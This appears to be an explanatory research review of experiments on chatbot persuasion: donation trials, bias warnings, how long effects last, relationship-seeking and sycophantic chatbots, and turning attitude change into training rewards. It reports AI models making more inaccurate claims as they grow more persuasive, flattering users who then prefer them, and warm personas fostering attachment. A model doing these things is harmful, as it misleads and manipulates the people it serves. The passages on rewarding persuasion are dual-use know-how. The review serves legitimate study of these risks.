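The donation experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* measured behaviour. Its 2,888 participants each received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, chose how much of it to give to Save the Children. Of the participants, 1,528 had talked to Claude Opus 4.6, 1,019 to a professional canvasser, and 341 to a chatbot about a non-political topic.

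The researchers tried to make the comparison fair. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. They earned £140 an hour, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best performers. Claude was told to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

People who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average than the control group, and people who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more. The study describes Claude as more than three times as effective, but that ratio is uncertain because the control group was small and the canvassers' effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The direct difference between Claude and the canvassers is more certain, at 14.7 pence with an interval of 11.3 to 18.1.

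Claude raised the share of people who gave anything by 6.0 percentage points compared with the canvassers. Among those who gave, the average gift was 12.9 pence higher. The comparison of gift sizes is weaker evidence because it includes only donors, and the conversations affected who became a donor, so randomly assigning people to the full groups doesn't make the donors in each group comparable.

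Three earlier experiments in the project measured participants' agreement with policy statements. Compared with an unrelated chat, ordinary people recruited online shifted agreement by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, the winners of an online persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters by 8.3. The AI models shifted it by about 13 points.

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool. It showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the participant, and what the AI would have written at any point. Their effect on participants rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be due to chance.

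Limiting the AI to about the length and speed of the debaters' messages made a much larger difference, eliminating its advantage over the coached debaters. Under this limit, it made around 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the kinds of persuader, those who made more claims tended to be more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate. The restriction changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

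Participants were also poor at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Asking users whether a chatbot misled them would therefore miss much of the misinformation in these conversations.

### Guessing the purpose

Participants may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Lin and colleagues told their US participants that the study was about how humans and AI interact and that the AI was neutral. They revealed its real purpose only at the debriefing. (Nature Asia (2025) reported that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, but the researchers' own account of the US procedure contradicts this.)

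People can notice that a chatbot keeps praising one candidate even when the experiment has a cover story. Comparing two opposed chatbots doesn't solve this, because each group can guess which side its chatbot favours. Comparing AI with human persuaders is safer, because both groups heard an argument for a position and neither was told whether it came from a person.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that a small part of the AI's effect on attitudes was still detectable months later, which is hard to explain if people were only saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. This is good evidence that some of the change was real, but it doesn't show how much of the immediate effect was real.

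### Asking the question beforehand

The first questionnaire may change the result. Moore and colleagues warned that people may stick to their earlier answers, which would hide a real effect. Writing about a political issue before the conversation could also harden people's views. Two of the referees for the election study, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, asked whether this had made participants inclined to resist persuasion.

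Both groups in a trial answer the same first questionnaire, so a shift that affects everyone equally cancels out when the groups are compared. The questionnaire could still bias the result if it changes how people respond to the chatbot. Researchers can test for this with the Solomon four-group design, which omits the first questionnaire for a random half of the participants. The drawback is that estimates from that half are less precise, because they can't be adjusted for first answers.

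### Intentions and actions

The election experiments recorded how people said they would vote, not turnout or ballots, and one referee criticised them for not measuring any real behaviour. The petition experiments showed that the chatbots that change opinions the most aren't necessarily the ones that change actions the most, so a shift in stated preference can't be used as a measure of votes.

Donations avoid this problem, but only at low stakes. Giving away part of a £1 bonus that arrived minutes earlier is easier than setting up a monthly payment, and much easier than resigning from a job. The donation result shows that a chatbot can affect a real choice, but the size of that effect is a poor guide to how much a chatbot would affect bigger choices.

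### Paid attention

People in these trials earned money for reading and replying, and the expert-persuader study also used a language model to screen out participants who didn't engage. But a voter can ignore a campaign chatbot's message. If a conversation moves people by 10 points when they finish it, but only one in ten of the people a campaign contacts would finish it, the average effect across everyone contacted is about 1 point.

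An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain raised a related concern about the election study, which was that its participants had volunteered and knew they were in an experiment. The expert-persuader study found that the AI's advantage over humans held in people's first session and in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined. This suggests that the advantage holds across most kinds of volunteers, but it can't show how people who would never volunteer would react.

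For some uses of chatbots, experiments may instead underestimate influence. An unhappy employee asking for advice about her job probably cares more about the answer than a paid participant cares about an assigned policy question, and she may come back every evening for a month.

In all of these experiments, the researchers told the model to persuade, and in most of them they also gave it a strategy that had worked before. The results therefore show what the models can do when asked to change people's minds, but not how much the same models influence users who come for help with a decision when the chatbot has no such instructions.

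### A warning about bias

DiGiuseppe and Robison changed what people believed about a chatbot while keeping the chatbot the same. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person had three rounds of conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which tried to talk them out of that belief.

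Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw a blank waiting screen. Another quarter read a general warning that AI systems can be biased. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. Half of this last group also learned about political donations and remarks by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party. All of this material was true, but the researchers selected it to suit each participant.

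Agreement with the mistaken belief, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 1.20 points in the group that saw no warning and by 0.86 in the group that saw the strongest one. The strongest warning reduced persuasion by 28% (confidence interval 16% to 40%). In the group that saw no warning, 34.4% of people fully reversed their view, compared with 22.1% in the group that saw the strongest one. The general warning made almost no difference.

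After the strongest warning, participants wrote more and argued more, but they didn't become noticeably more dismissive. This suggests they resisted the arguments rather than ignoring them, although some may have taken the warning as a hint that the researchers expected resistance.

The 28% is a share of the raw change, because everyone in the experiment talked to the persuading chatbot. The researchers selected people who agreed with a mistaken statement, and some of them would probably have agreed less the second time anyway. If 0.20 points of the change would have happened without the chatbot, the warning removed 0.34 of the remaining 1.00 points, or 34%.

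The same model with the same instructions was considerably less persuasive after users read a few sentences about its politics. Its influence therefore depended on what users thought of it as well as on what it wrote. Participants in the US election experiment had heard that the AI was neutral, and it might have persuaded them less if they had suspected it of working for the other side.

### How far studies disagree

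*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies that compared language models with human persuaders, with 17,422 participants in total. On average, the models and the humans were about equally persuasive. The difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), which is less than half a point on a scale with a standard deviation of 22 points.

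This seems to contradict the expert-persuader study, in which the AI beat every group of humans. But the average combines studies with very different results. About 76% of the variation in those results came from differences between the studies rather than chance (the I² statistic). The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of the 12 estimates came from single written messages, which give a model no chance to answer objections.

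The studies also measured different outcomes. Some measured support for a policy, one measured how often people followed the persuader's suggestion in a quiz, and another asked people how effective a message seemed.

Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the disagreement by the type of model, the subject and whether people could reply. Together these factors seemed to account for 82% of the differences between studies, and conversations seemed more persuasive than single messages. The researchers warn that the analysis may be overfitted, since it estimated five effects from only 12 data points. It also found GPT-3 models more persuasive than GPT-4 models once the other factors were held constant, an implausible result that is another reason to suspect overfitting.

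A difference near zero means that the models had about as much influence as the humans did, and both may still have changed many people's minds.

### What developers have published

Developers have published evidence from trials, such as Google DeepMind's studies of manipulation, and from transcripts, such as Anthropic's analysis of Claude conversations. Developers' results on how a model responds to test prompts measure the model's propensity, so they can't be compared with the point changes measured in trials.

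Outside researchers have run trials on the major developers' models too. The expert-persuader study, which the UK AI Security Institute supported, included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Its researchers released the data behind their results, but only 24 example transcripts. They withheld the other transcripts partly for privacy and partly to prevent misuse. If each transcript were labelled with its effect on the participant, someone could use the set to train more persuasive models.

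## Effects that appear or fade over weeks

Participants in most of the trials described so far answered questions within minutes of the conversation, and the effect may be different a month later. If the unhappy employee is more inclined to resign after the chat, she may still feel that way in two months, or she may return to her old view by the weekend. If she talks to the chatbot every evening, an effect too small to notice on the first day may build up. She may also prefer the chatbot to an alternative at first but prefer the alternative by the end of the month.

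A measurement of influence therefore needs a date:

influence(t) = Yₜ(with) − Yₜ(without)

The comparison group has to answer the later questionnaire too. Suppose two groups of employees start at 50 on a 100-point scale of agreement with "I should leave my job". Straight after the conversation, the chatbot group is at 58 and the comparison group is still at 50. A month later, after the company has announced a pay rise, the two groups are at 54 and 46. The gap between them is still 8 points, but someone who looked only at the chatbot group would conclude that half the effect had faded.

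### Beliefs after a single conversation

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports the best-known example of a lasting effect. Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which gave them evidence against their own version of the theory. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated. The conversations reduced belief in the theory by about 20% on average. The researchers questioned participants in the first of their two studies again after ten days and after two months, and concluded that the effect "persisted undiminished for at least 2 months" (quoted in Nieman Lab).

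In 2026, *Science*, the journal that published the paper, issued an expression of concern about it. According to a summary by Phelan for the journal's publisher, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had put extra rows in the public dataset. The researchers say the findings still hold in a reanalysis, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data on 2,094 people, 748 of them in the study with follow-ups. The accompanying summary still reports a reduction of about 20% that remained after two months. The original team did the reanalysis, but the data and code are public, so other researchers can check it.

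A later project tested the same approach on 1,514 Americans who believed conspiracy theories about the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports that a single conversation may also make people less susceptible to conspiracy theories about future events. If so, a follow-up that only repeats the original question would miss part of the effect.

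Effects on policy attitudes have faded much more. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), UK adults discussed a political issue with GPT-4o for about nine minutes on average. One month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* followed up after a median of ten months and found that the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or about a seventh.

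These two results don't fit a constant rate of fading. If 40% of an effect survived each month, only about one ten-thousandth of it (0.4¹⁰) would remain after ten months. Perhaps most of the effect disappears within weeks and the rest fades slowly. But the two experiments also used different models and issues, so the difference between their results may be unrelated to timing. A single trial that questioned people after a week, a month and a year would show much more clearly how the effect fades.

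Effects are also harder to detect once they have faded. By the rule of thumb for sample sizes, detecting the ten-month effect of 1.9 points takes about 46 times as many people as detecting an effect of 12.9 points. The donation experiment in the same project found no detectable effect on donations about four and a half months later. If that effect had shrunk as much as the effect on attitudes, the original 21 pence would have become 3 pence. The original estimate for the human canvassers had a margin of error of about 5 pence, so a follow-up of similar precision could easily miss an effect of 3 pence.

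It isn't clear why beliefs in conspiracy theories stay changed when policy attitudes drift back. The length of the follow-up can't be the reason, since the policy effect had shrunk by more than half after one month and the conspiracy effect was intact after two. One possibility is that the conspiracy conversations answered each person's own reasons for a factual belief, and that few people later came across a reply to those answers. By contrast, people hear arguments from both sides about taxes and immigration all the time.

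The evidence on moral judgements is weak. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) had about 50 people talk to both a neutral chatbot and one that argued for a moral position. An index of how far their judgements moved in the intended direction was 0.107 higher for the persuading chatbot straight afterwards and 0.128 higher two weeks later. The index also rose for the neutral chatbot. The reported test statistic implies that the 95% interval for the two-week gap runs from roughly zero to 0.25, so the effect could have grown, stayed the same or faded almost completely.

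An effect on opinion can fade and still have permanent consequences. If the employee's support for resigning is 13 points higher on Monday evening, and she sends her resignation letter on Tuesday but returns to her old opinion by Christmas, a follow-up survey of opinions then would record almost no influence.

### Four weeks with a would-be friend

Most chatbot users have more than one conversation. *Talk2AI* (2026) points out that existing studies often measure attitudes immediately after a single exposure, and provides a dataset in which each person discussed one topic with one model repeatedly over four weeks. Each person was randomly assigned one of four models, so the data are better suited to comparing the models with each other than to measuring any model's effect relative to no conversation.

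The four-week relationship trial by Kirk and colleagues enrolled 2,028 people, who talked to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B for five to ten minutes each weekday. The researchers used a steering vector, an adjustable change to the model's internal activity, to create five settings that ranged from cold and formal replies to warm ones that sought a relationship with the user. At the warm end, replies included jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, and expressions of interest in the user. The researchers also randomized whether people discussed personal and emotional matters or UK policy, and whether the model had access to earlier conversations.

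In a second study, another 1,506 people had one session and answered questions again about a month later. Both samples came from the same pool of volunteers, but participants were not randomly assigned to the two studies, so people willing to commit to a month of daily conversations may differ from those who sign up for one session.

In the month-long trial, for example, one effect faded, two grew and one seemed to change sign. The figures are differences between groups on 100-point scales.

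| Groups compared | Rating | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding model | How engaging the model is | 11 | 4 |
| Emotional minus political topics | Reliance on the model | 7.2 | 10.1 |
| Emotional minus political topics | Comfort with sharing personal information | 4.2 | 9.3 |
| Emotional minus political topics | How engaging the model is | 2.6 | about −1.6 |

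The relationship-seeking models lost 62% of their lead in engagement. Their ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the colder models rose by 0.19. So slightly more than half of the convergence came from people rating the colder models higher over time.

The last figure in the table is calculated from the researchers' results, not reported by them. Emotional conversations began with a lead of 2.6 points, which shrank by 0.22 points per session. At that rate, the lead would reach zero at about session 13, and the total loss over the 19 sessions after the first would be 4.2 points. Kirk and colleagues fitted a straight line to the ratings and did not test whether the difference at the end was distinguishable from zero, so a reversal is the best reading of the trend but hasn't been established.

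Attachment followed a different pattern from enjoyment. Averaged over the month, people with relationship-seeking models reported 6.0 points more sadness when the week's conversations ended, and 2.7 points more reliance. Sadness rose by 1.9 points a week across all the settings, and faster at the warmer ones. Some of the general rise may reflect the end of a paid study, but the researchers paid everyone on the same terms, so this can't easily explain the difference between the settings. People also felt 10.3 points better understood by the relationship-seeking models on average, but this feeling declined over the weeks, and faster with the warmer models.

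The researchers also looked for attachment in behaviour. At the end, participants could spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high as in the single-session study, although that comparison isn't randomised.

After four weeks, people who had talked to relationship-seeking models were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. They also believed somewhat more strongly that AI systems are conscious. The single-session study detected neither effect. This suggests that repetition matters, but the difference could partly come from how recently people had talked to the model. People in the month-long trial answered on the day of their last conversation, while people in the single-session study answered a month after their only one.

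Four weeks of these conversations brought no discernible psychosocial benefit. The estimated effect of relationship-seeking on emotional health, which combined measures of depression, anxiety and well-being, was 0.00 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). For social health, which covered loneliness and social connections, it was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but a small average effect over a month. People who discussed emotional matters ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who discussed policy. Their emotional health was about the same as the single-session group's, so the researchers suggest a missed opportunity rather than direct harm.

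Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, the kind developers typically use for training, systematically overestimate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking behaviour. The engagement ratings support this, since the warm model's lead over the cold one was nearly three times as large in the first session as it was later. But the lead didn't reverse, so a developer choosing between the two on first-session ratings would have made the same choice at session 20. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the two at any point. The more serious problem with early ratings may be that they don't measure attachment, which grew as the engagement lead shrank.

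The researchers sorted people by whether their liking for the model and their sadness at parting from it rose or fell. They found that 23% wanted the model more while liking it less. They estimate that one extra person develops this pattern for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. These individual results are less certain than the averages, because each person gave only four weekly ratings of sadness and chance must have put some people in the wrong category.

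### Three weeks of agreement

A chatbot can also please people by agreeing with them, which researchers call sycophancy. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested its effects over time in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Their results cover 1,364 US adults randomly assigned to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations where the user might be making a mistake, so agreement could do harm. Typical conversations with a sycophantic chatbot may therefore have smaller effects.

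Users of the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral version. The difference of 0.19 points is about 0.2 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a normal distribution, a randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than one from the neutral group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. Nobody would notice a change of this size in one user, but if it is real and lasts, it could matter across hundreds of millions of users, as Ibrahim and colleagues argue.

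There are reasons to be cautious about the first of those conditions. The researchers had registered satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, not as one of their four primary outcomes. Three of the primary outcomes did not differ detectably between the sycophantic and neutral groups: how well people felt understood by other humans, their intellectual humility, and whether they rated themselves above others. The fourth outcome was where people preferred to take personal problems. They usually preferred friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations) in the sycophantic group. The time people spent with others and their emotional well-being didn't change.

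The shift in where people would go for advice appeared early and persisted. But the feeling of being understood by the chatbot grew over the three weeks, and grew faster in the sycophantic group, even though the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, this feeling declined. The two trials used different models and tested different behaviours (agreement in one, friendliness in the other), so it is too early to say whether people generally tire of feeling understood by a chatbot.

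In a separate study, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three versions, unlabeled, for three messages each and choose the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic version got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Together with the three-week trial, this suggests that many users would pick a chatbot that slightly lowers their satisfaction with other people, but the two studies had different participants, so neither observed both effects in the same users.

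### What a longer study costs

The most obvious problem with measuring later is that some people drop out. In the four-week trial, 1,820 of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation reached the final session. In the three-week trial, 15.7% of the people with a chatbot didn't complete all 12 sessions, and 10% of the group without one didn't complete both surveys. Neither trial found a significant difference in dropout rates between versions of the chatbot. Similar rates are reassuring but not conclusive, because the versions might still lose different kinds of people, such as those who find a warm chatbot cloying or lonely people put off by a cold one.

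Suppose that everyone who missed a session in the three-week trial had given no ratings. Dropout could then explain the whole 0.19-point difference in satisfaction only if the missing people in the sycophantic group were 0.19 ÷ 0.157, or 1.2 points, more satisfied than those who stayed, with no such gap in the neutral group. A gap that large is more than a standard deviation, which seems unlikely. If 60% of people had dropped out, a gap of 0.3 points would have been enough.

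Contamination from other chatbots also gets worse as a study gets longer. In the year before the four-week trial, a third of its participants had used AI for companionship or emotional support, mostly general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. If 30% of a comparison group gets the same influence from another chatbot, a true effect of 10 points will look like 7.

In a randomised trial, outside events such as an election or a heatwave affect all the groups, so their effects cancel out on average when the groups are compared. But over months, more happens in people's lives that is unrelated to the chatbot, which adds noise when the chatbot's effect may be shrinking. Waiting also delays using the result in training.

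### A year with AI companions

No trial described here kept people talking to an assigned model for a year. To study periods that long, researchers usually have to follow people who have already chosen to use a chatbot. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later.

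People who used the characters intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and those who were still heavily engaged reported lower well-being. The associations are small. After adjustment for initial well-being, users one standard deviation above average in initial intensity had well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later through continued heavy use. The researchers found no significant direct link between early use and later well-being.

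Their proposed explanation is that time with an AI companion replaces time with people. Heavier users did report less in-person contact, and people with less contact reported lower well-being. But the researchers asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, alongside current use and well-being, so the order of events could be the reverse. Someone who becomes depressed may see friends less and turn to a chatbot for company. Something else could also cause all three changes. For example, someone who moves to a new city may lose contact with friends, feel worse and use the chatbot more. Adjusting for well-being a year earlier doesn't account for causes that arose during the year.

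Dropout is much more serious here than in the trials, at 62.9%. Most of it seems accidental, because about 700 of the 743 missing people had stopped using Prolific, the website where the researchers recruited them. But the people who came back were not typical, as they had lower well-being at the start and used the characters less intensively. The researchers adjusted for this with a Heckman correction, which estimates each person's chance of returning from information such as how many Prolific tasks they had completed, then accounts for that chance in the main analysis. The correction can't account for everything the researchers didn't measure. They also had no information about changes that Character.AI made to its models during the year, so people may have been using a different model by the end.

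A randomised trial avoids the problem of direction because people are assigned to use the chatbot at random. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people either to talk to Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. It found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. With about 90 people in each group, however, a simple comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, twice the size of the effect on satisfaction in the study of sycophancy. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported a greater effect on their relationships. That perception wasn't randomly assigned, so this finding has the same weakness as a survey.

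The trials and the survey don't necessarily contradict each other. The trials studied people who accepted an assigned chatbot for a few weeks, while half of the Character.AI users had already been on the service for more than a year when the survey began. A small harm might appear only in people who seek out a companion, or only after many months. Unhappy people might also use companions more, with the companions themselves making little difference. A trial that recruited existing users and paid a random half of them to stop for a month would help separate these explanations, though it would measure the effect of stopping a long habit rather than starting one.

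### Whether dependence scales measure dependence

Long studies often try to measure dependence with a questionnaire, but there is reason to doubt that existing questionnaires work. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) asked 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly whether they felt dependent on them, and 74 agreed. Yet when they answered questions from published scales of AI dependence, even those 74 scored on the "disagree" side overall.

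People who felt more dependent tended to agree more with items such as "I rely too much on AI chatbots" (a correlation of 0.44), so the answers help to rank people by how dependent they feel. But the scales seem to give wrong results when researchers use a fixed score to decide who is dependent.

Milton and colleagues think this is because many scales borrow from clinical ideas of addiction, and so ask about distress or being unable to bear losing access. Their participants instead described using a chatbot several times a day, for nearly everything, and handing over learning and decisions that they used to manage themselves. Some felt their abilities were getting worse as a result. Frequency of use distinguished the two groups, but the length of a single session didn't.

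People's own reports aren't a perfect standard either, since someone may say "dependent" and mean only that the chatbot is very useful. The reliance measure in the four-week trial has the same ambiguity, because it was based partly on whether people said they had acted on the model's advice or used its information. An employee who followed good advice about her pension would score higher on it. A more direct test of dependence would be to take the chatbot away for a few days and see whether she could still make such decisions.

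## Turning a measured change into a training reward

Researchers have used measured changes in people's attitudes to make chatbots more persuasive. A team from AISI and several universities did this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the study in which 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. The team ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their support for a political position, discussed it with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The team trained a reward model on the ratings from the first experiment, then tested in the next two whether chatbots that used it were more persuasive.

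### A reward model trained on attitude change

The researchers started with 56,283 conversations and the participants' answers before and after each one. They cut every conversation into partial versions (the first exchange, the first two exchanges and so on) and trained GPT-4o to predict from each version how persuasive the whole conversation would be. They also trained it to predict the participant's next message, whether the participant would give the latest reply a thumbs-up, and how the participant would rate the conversation afterwards. These extra tasks were meant to stop the model from memorising quirks of the data.

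In the second experiment, each time a participant sent a message, the chatbot wrote 12 candidate replies. The reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score. (The third experiment used 20 candidates, according to the study's preprint.) Burtell and Woodside had anticipated this method in *Artificial Influence* (2023), comparing it to having a team of speechwriters and choosing the speech that seems most likely to work. The scores never changed the chatbot's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, so the method isn't reinforcement learning in the full sense.

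The method raised the average effect of two open Llama models by 2.3 points, or about a third, from a starting level of 7.3. The smaller model went from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, from a starting level of 9.8. The researchers suggest that these models' candidate replies may have been too similar for the choice between them to matter much.

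They also tried the simpler approach of training the Llama models to imitate the most successful conversations. These were the top quarter, ranked by how far the participant's final attitude exceeded the one predicted from their starting views and background. This training produced no detectable gain, possibly because many participants in the top quarter had moved for reasons unrelated to what the chatbot wrote, so the models were partly imitating conversations that ranked high by chance. The reward model was trained on equally noisy results, but its data also included the unsuccessful conversations, so it could learn how the two differed.

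The more persuasive replies were slightly less accurate. With the reward model, the Llama chatbots made about one more checkable claim per conversation, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. The reward model scored only persuasiveness, so it penalized a false claim only if the claim made the reply less convincing. But the false claims probably weren't what made the replies more persuasive. When the researchers told a Llama model to make information up, its accuracy fell by 2.5 points and it became no more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model that adds more and more facts to a conversation eventually runs out of reliable ones. In the combinations of model, instructions and training that the researchers expected to be most persuasive, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

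Several features of the design made this feasible. Each conversation lasted about nine minutes and covered a single issue. The researchers had chosen the side to argue for, so they knew which direction counted as success. Participants answered the same three questions straight afterwards, and fewer than 4% dropped out before doing so, which gave the researchers a score for almost every conversation within minutes of its end. They also needed only one batch of data to train the reward model. A developer who wants to reward what happens to users over the following month loses most of these advantages.

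### Why persuasion looked easy to train

Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2021 that persuasion and engagement are unusually well suited to machine learning. A model can try to persuade someone within minutes or hours, so it doesn't need to plan far ahead, and feedback is plentiful. The model can start by imitating skilled human persuaders, and the attitude a person expresses during the conversation gives an early indication of whether the persuasion is working. Training a model to give correct explanations is harder because experts have to check them, whereas anyone can report whether an argument convinced them. Barnes also worried that developers might build persuasive systems unintentionally, by training on customer feedback that rewards telling people what they already believe.

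The AISI result supports Barnes's argument for using immediate reactions. A research team with no access to a developer's user base collected tens of thousands of scored conversations and used them to improve a small model considerably. Imitation did less well than Barnes might have expected, although the models were imitating other chatbots, not expert humans. She also thought a model could learn far more easily from a reward based on someone's opinion several days later than from one that required it to act in the world for months or years. That seems right as long as the conversation itself is short, since the score still applies to a single conversation.

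Barnes's premises hold much less well for outcomes that depend on weeks of use. The relevant behaviour may be spread over dozens of conversations. Feedback is scarcer because it comes only from people who answer a later survey, and most people in the year-long study of Character.AI users did not. Early reactions can also mislead. In the four-week relationship trial, attachment grew while the warm chatbots were losing their lead in engagement. In Barnes's most optimistic scenario, long-term opinion change stays hard to optimise because the data are hard to get and nobody has a strong incentive to optimise it well over years. Her argument therefore gives little reason to expect slow forms of influence to be easy to train.

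### What a reward has to supply

Reinforcement learning requires a number for each conversation, or at least for each stretch of behaviour it reinforces. The number should mostly reflect what the model did, and must be cheap and quick enough to collect many thousands of times. Mathematics problems with known answers meet these requirements almost perfectly, which is one reason developers train on them so heavily.

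| Requirement | Mathematics problem | Attitude straight after a conversation | Outcome after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number for each conversation | Right or wrong | A rating, if the user answers | One number for the whole month, if the user answers |
| Low noise | Almost no noise | A lot of noise | Usually more, as other events intervene |
| Low cost | Computing time only | A few minutes of someone's time | The same, plus finding the person again |
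| Speed | Seconds | Minutes | 28 days |
| A clear cause | The model's answer | Mostly the conversation | All the conversations and the rest of the user's life |

A randomised trial estimates the chatbot's average effect on a group, not its effect in each conversation. If the chatbot group ends up 3 points above the comparison group, assigning +3 to every conversation would teach the model nothing, because training works by making higher-scoring conversations more likely than lower-scoring ones. For each person, the developer has only a final answer or a change score, which also reflects everything else that affected that person.

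Reinforcement learning can use such a number even if nobody knows what each person would have done without the chatbot. A chatbot chooses its replies partly at random, so two users in the same situation can get different replies by chance, much as they would in a randomized trial. Influence is defined as Y(with) − Y(without), and only the first term depends on the chatbot's replies. Any change to the model that raises the average Y(with) by 1 point therefore also raises the average influence by 1 point. A developer could use the raw outcome as the reward and still train the model in the right direction on average, provided that the replies don't affect who answers the survey, but the reward will be badly wrong about the influence in most individual conversations.

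Money is probably not the main obstacle. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) describes a small reinforcement learning run of 500 updates with 64 examples each, or 32,000 examples in total. Its rewards came from mathematical formulas for how different kinds of people revise their beliefs, so it needed no human participants. Paying someone, say, £2 per example to answer a follow-up survey instead would have cost £64,000. A large developer could easily afford that, and even a hundred times as much.

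### People can't start again

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, has a model attempt the same task several times, such as making eight attempts at one mathematics problem. It compares each attempt's score with the group's average, then makes the better attempts more probable. This comparison works because every attempt starts from exactly the same point, so any difference in scores must come from the attempts themselves.

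The unhappy employee can have a given conversation only once. If the chatbot tells her that people in jobs like hers never get out, the developer cannot then test how she would have responded to a comparison of salaries instead, because she has already heard the first reply. The developer can give the two replies to different people, but then any difference in how they respond may come partly from the people rather than the replies.

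Software can play the listener instead, and it can be restarted as often as necessary. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train small Llama models to persuade another Llama model, and they also became more persuasive towards models that weren't used in training. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) reads the simulated listener's internal belief state after every turn, so each reply gets its own reward. A real user can't be restarted or have their beliefs read this way. Moore and colleagues also found that language models only prompted to play the listener don't change their beliefs the way people do.

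### How the noise enters training

The basic rule for adjusting a model from rewards is the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = average of (R − b) × Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | xₜ)

Here θ is the model's weights, J(θ) is its average reward, and ∇ gives the change in weights that increases a quantity fastest. The policy π gives the probability of reply yₜ given the conversation so far, xₜ. R is the reward, and b is a baseline, usually the outcome a developer would have expected for that user anyway.

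For each reply in the conversation, the training program calculates which change to the weights would make that reply more probable. It adds these changes together and multiplies the total by R − b. The resulting change makes all the replies more probable if the user's outcome was better than expected, and less probable if it was worse. The program averages these changes over a batch of conversations, adjusts the weights slightly in that direction, and repeats the process with new conversations.

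Subtracting the baseline reduces the noise without changing the average direction of the training update. A first questionnaire helps here for the same reason it helps in a trial. But no baseline can account for a quarrel with a manager or a careless answer, so their effects remain in R − b along with the effect of the replies.

Suppose a chatbot answers half of its users frankly and flatters the other half, and the frank style leaves people 1 point better off on average. Suppose also that individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 22 points, like the belief changes in the PUPPET conversations. In a batch of 64 users, 32 get each style, so the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 22 × √(1/32 + 1/32), or 5.5 points. Because this is much larger than the true difference, the frank style will have the higher average in only about 57% of such batches. With 10,000 users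 in each batch, the standard error falls to 0.44 points, and the frank style will have the higher average about 99% of the time.

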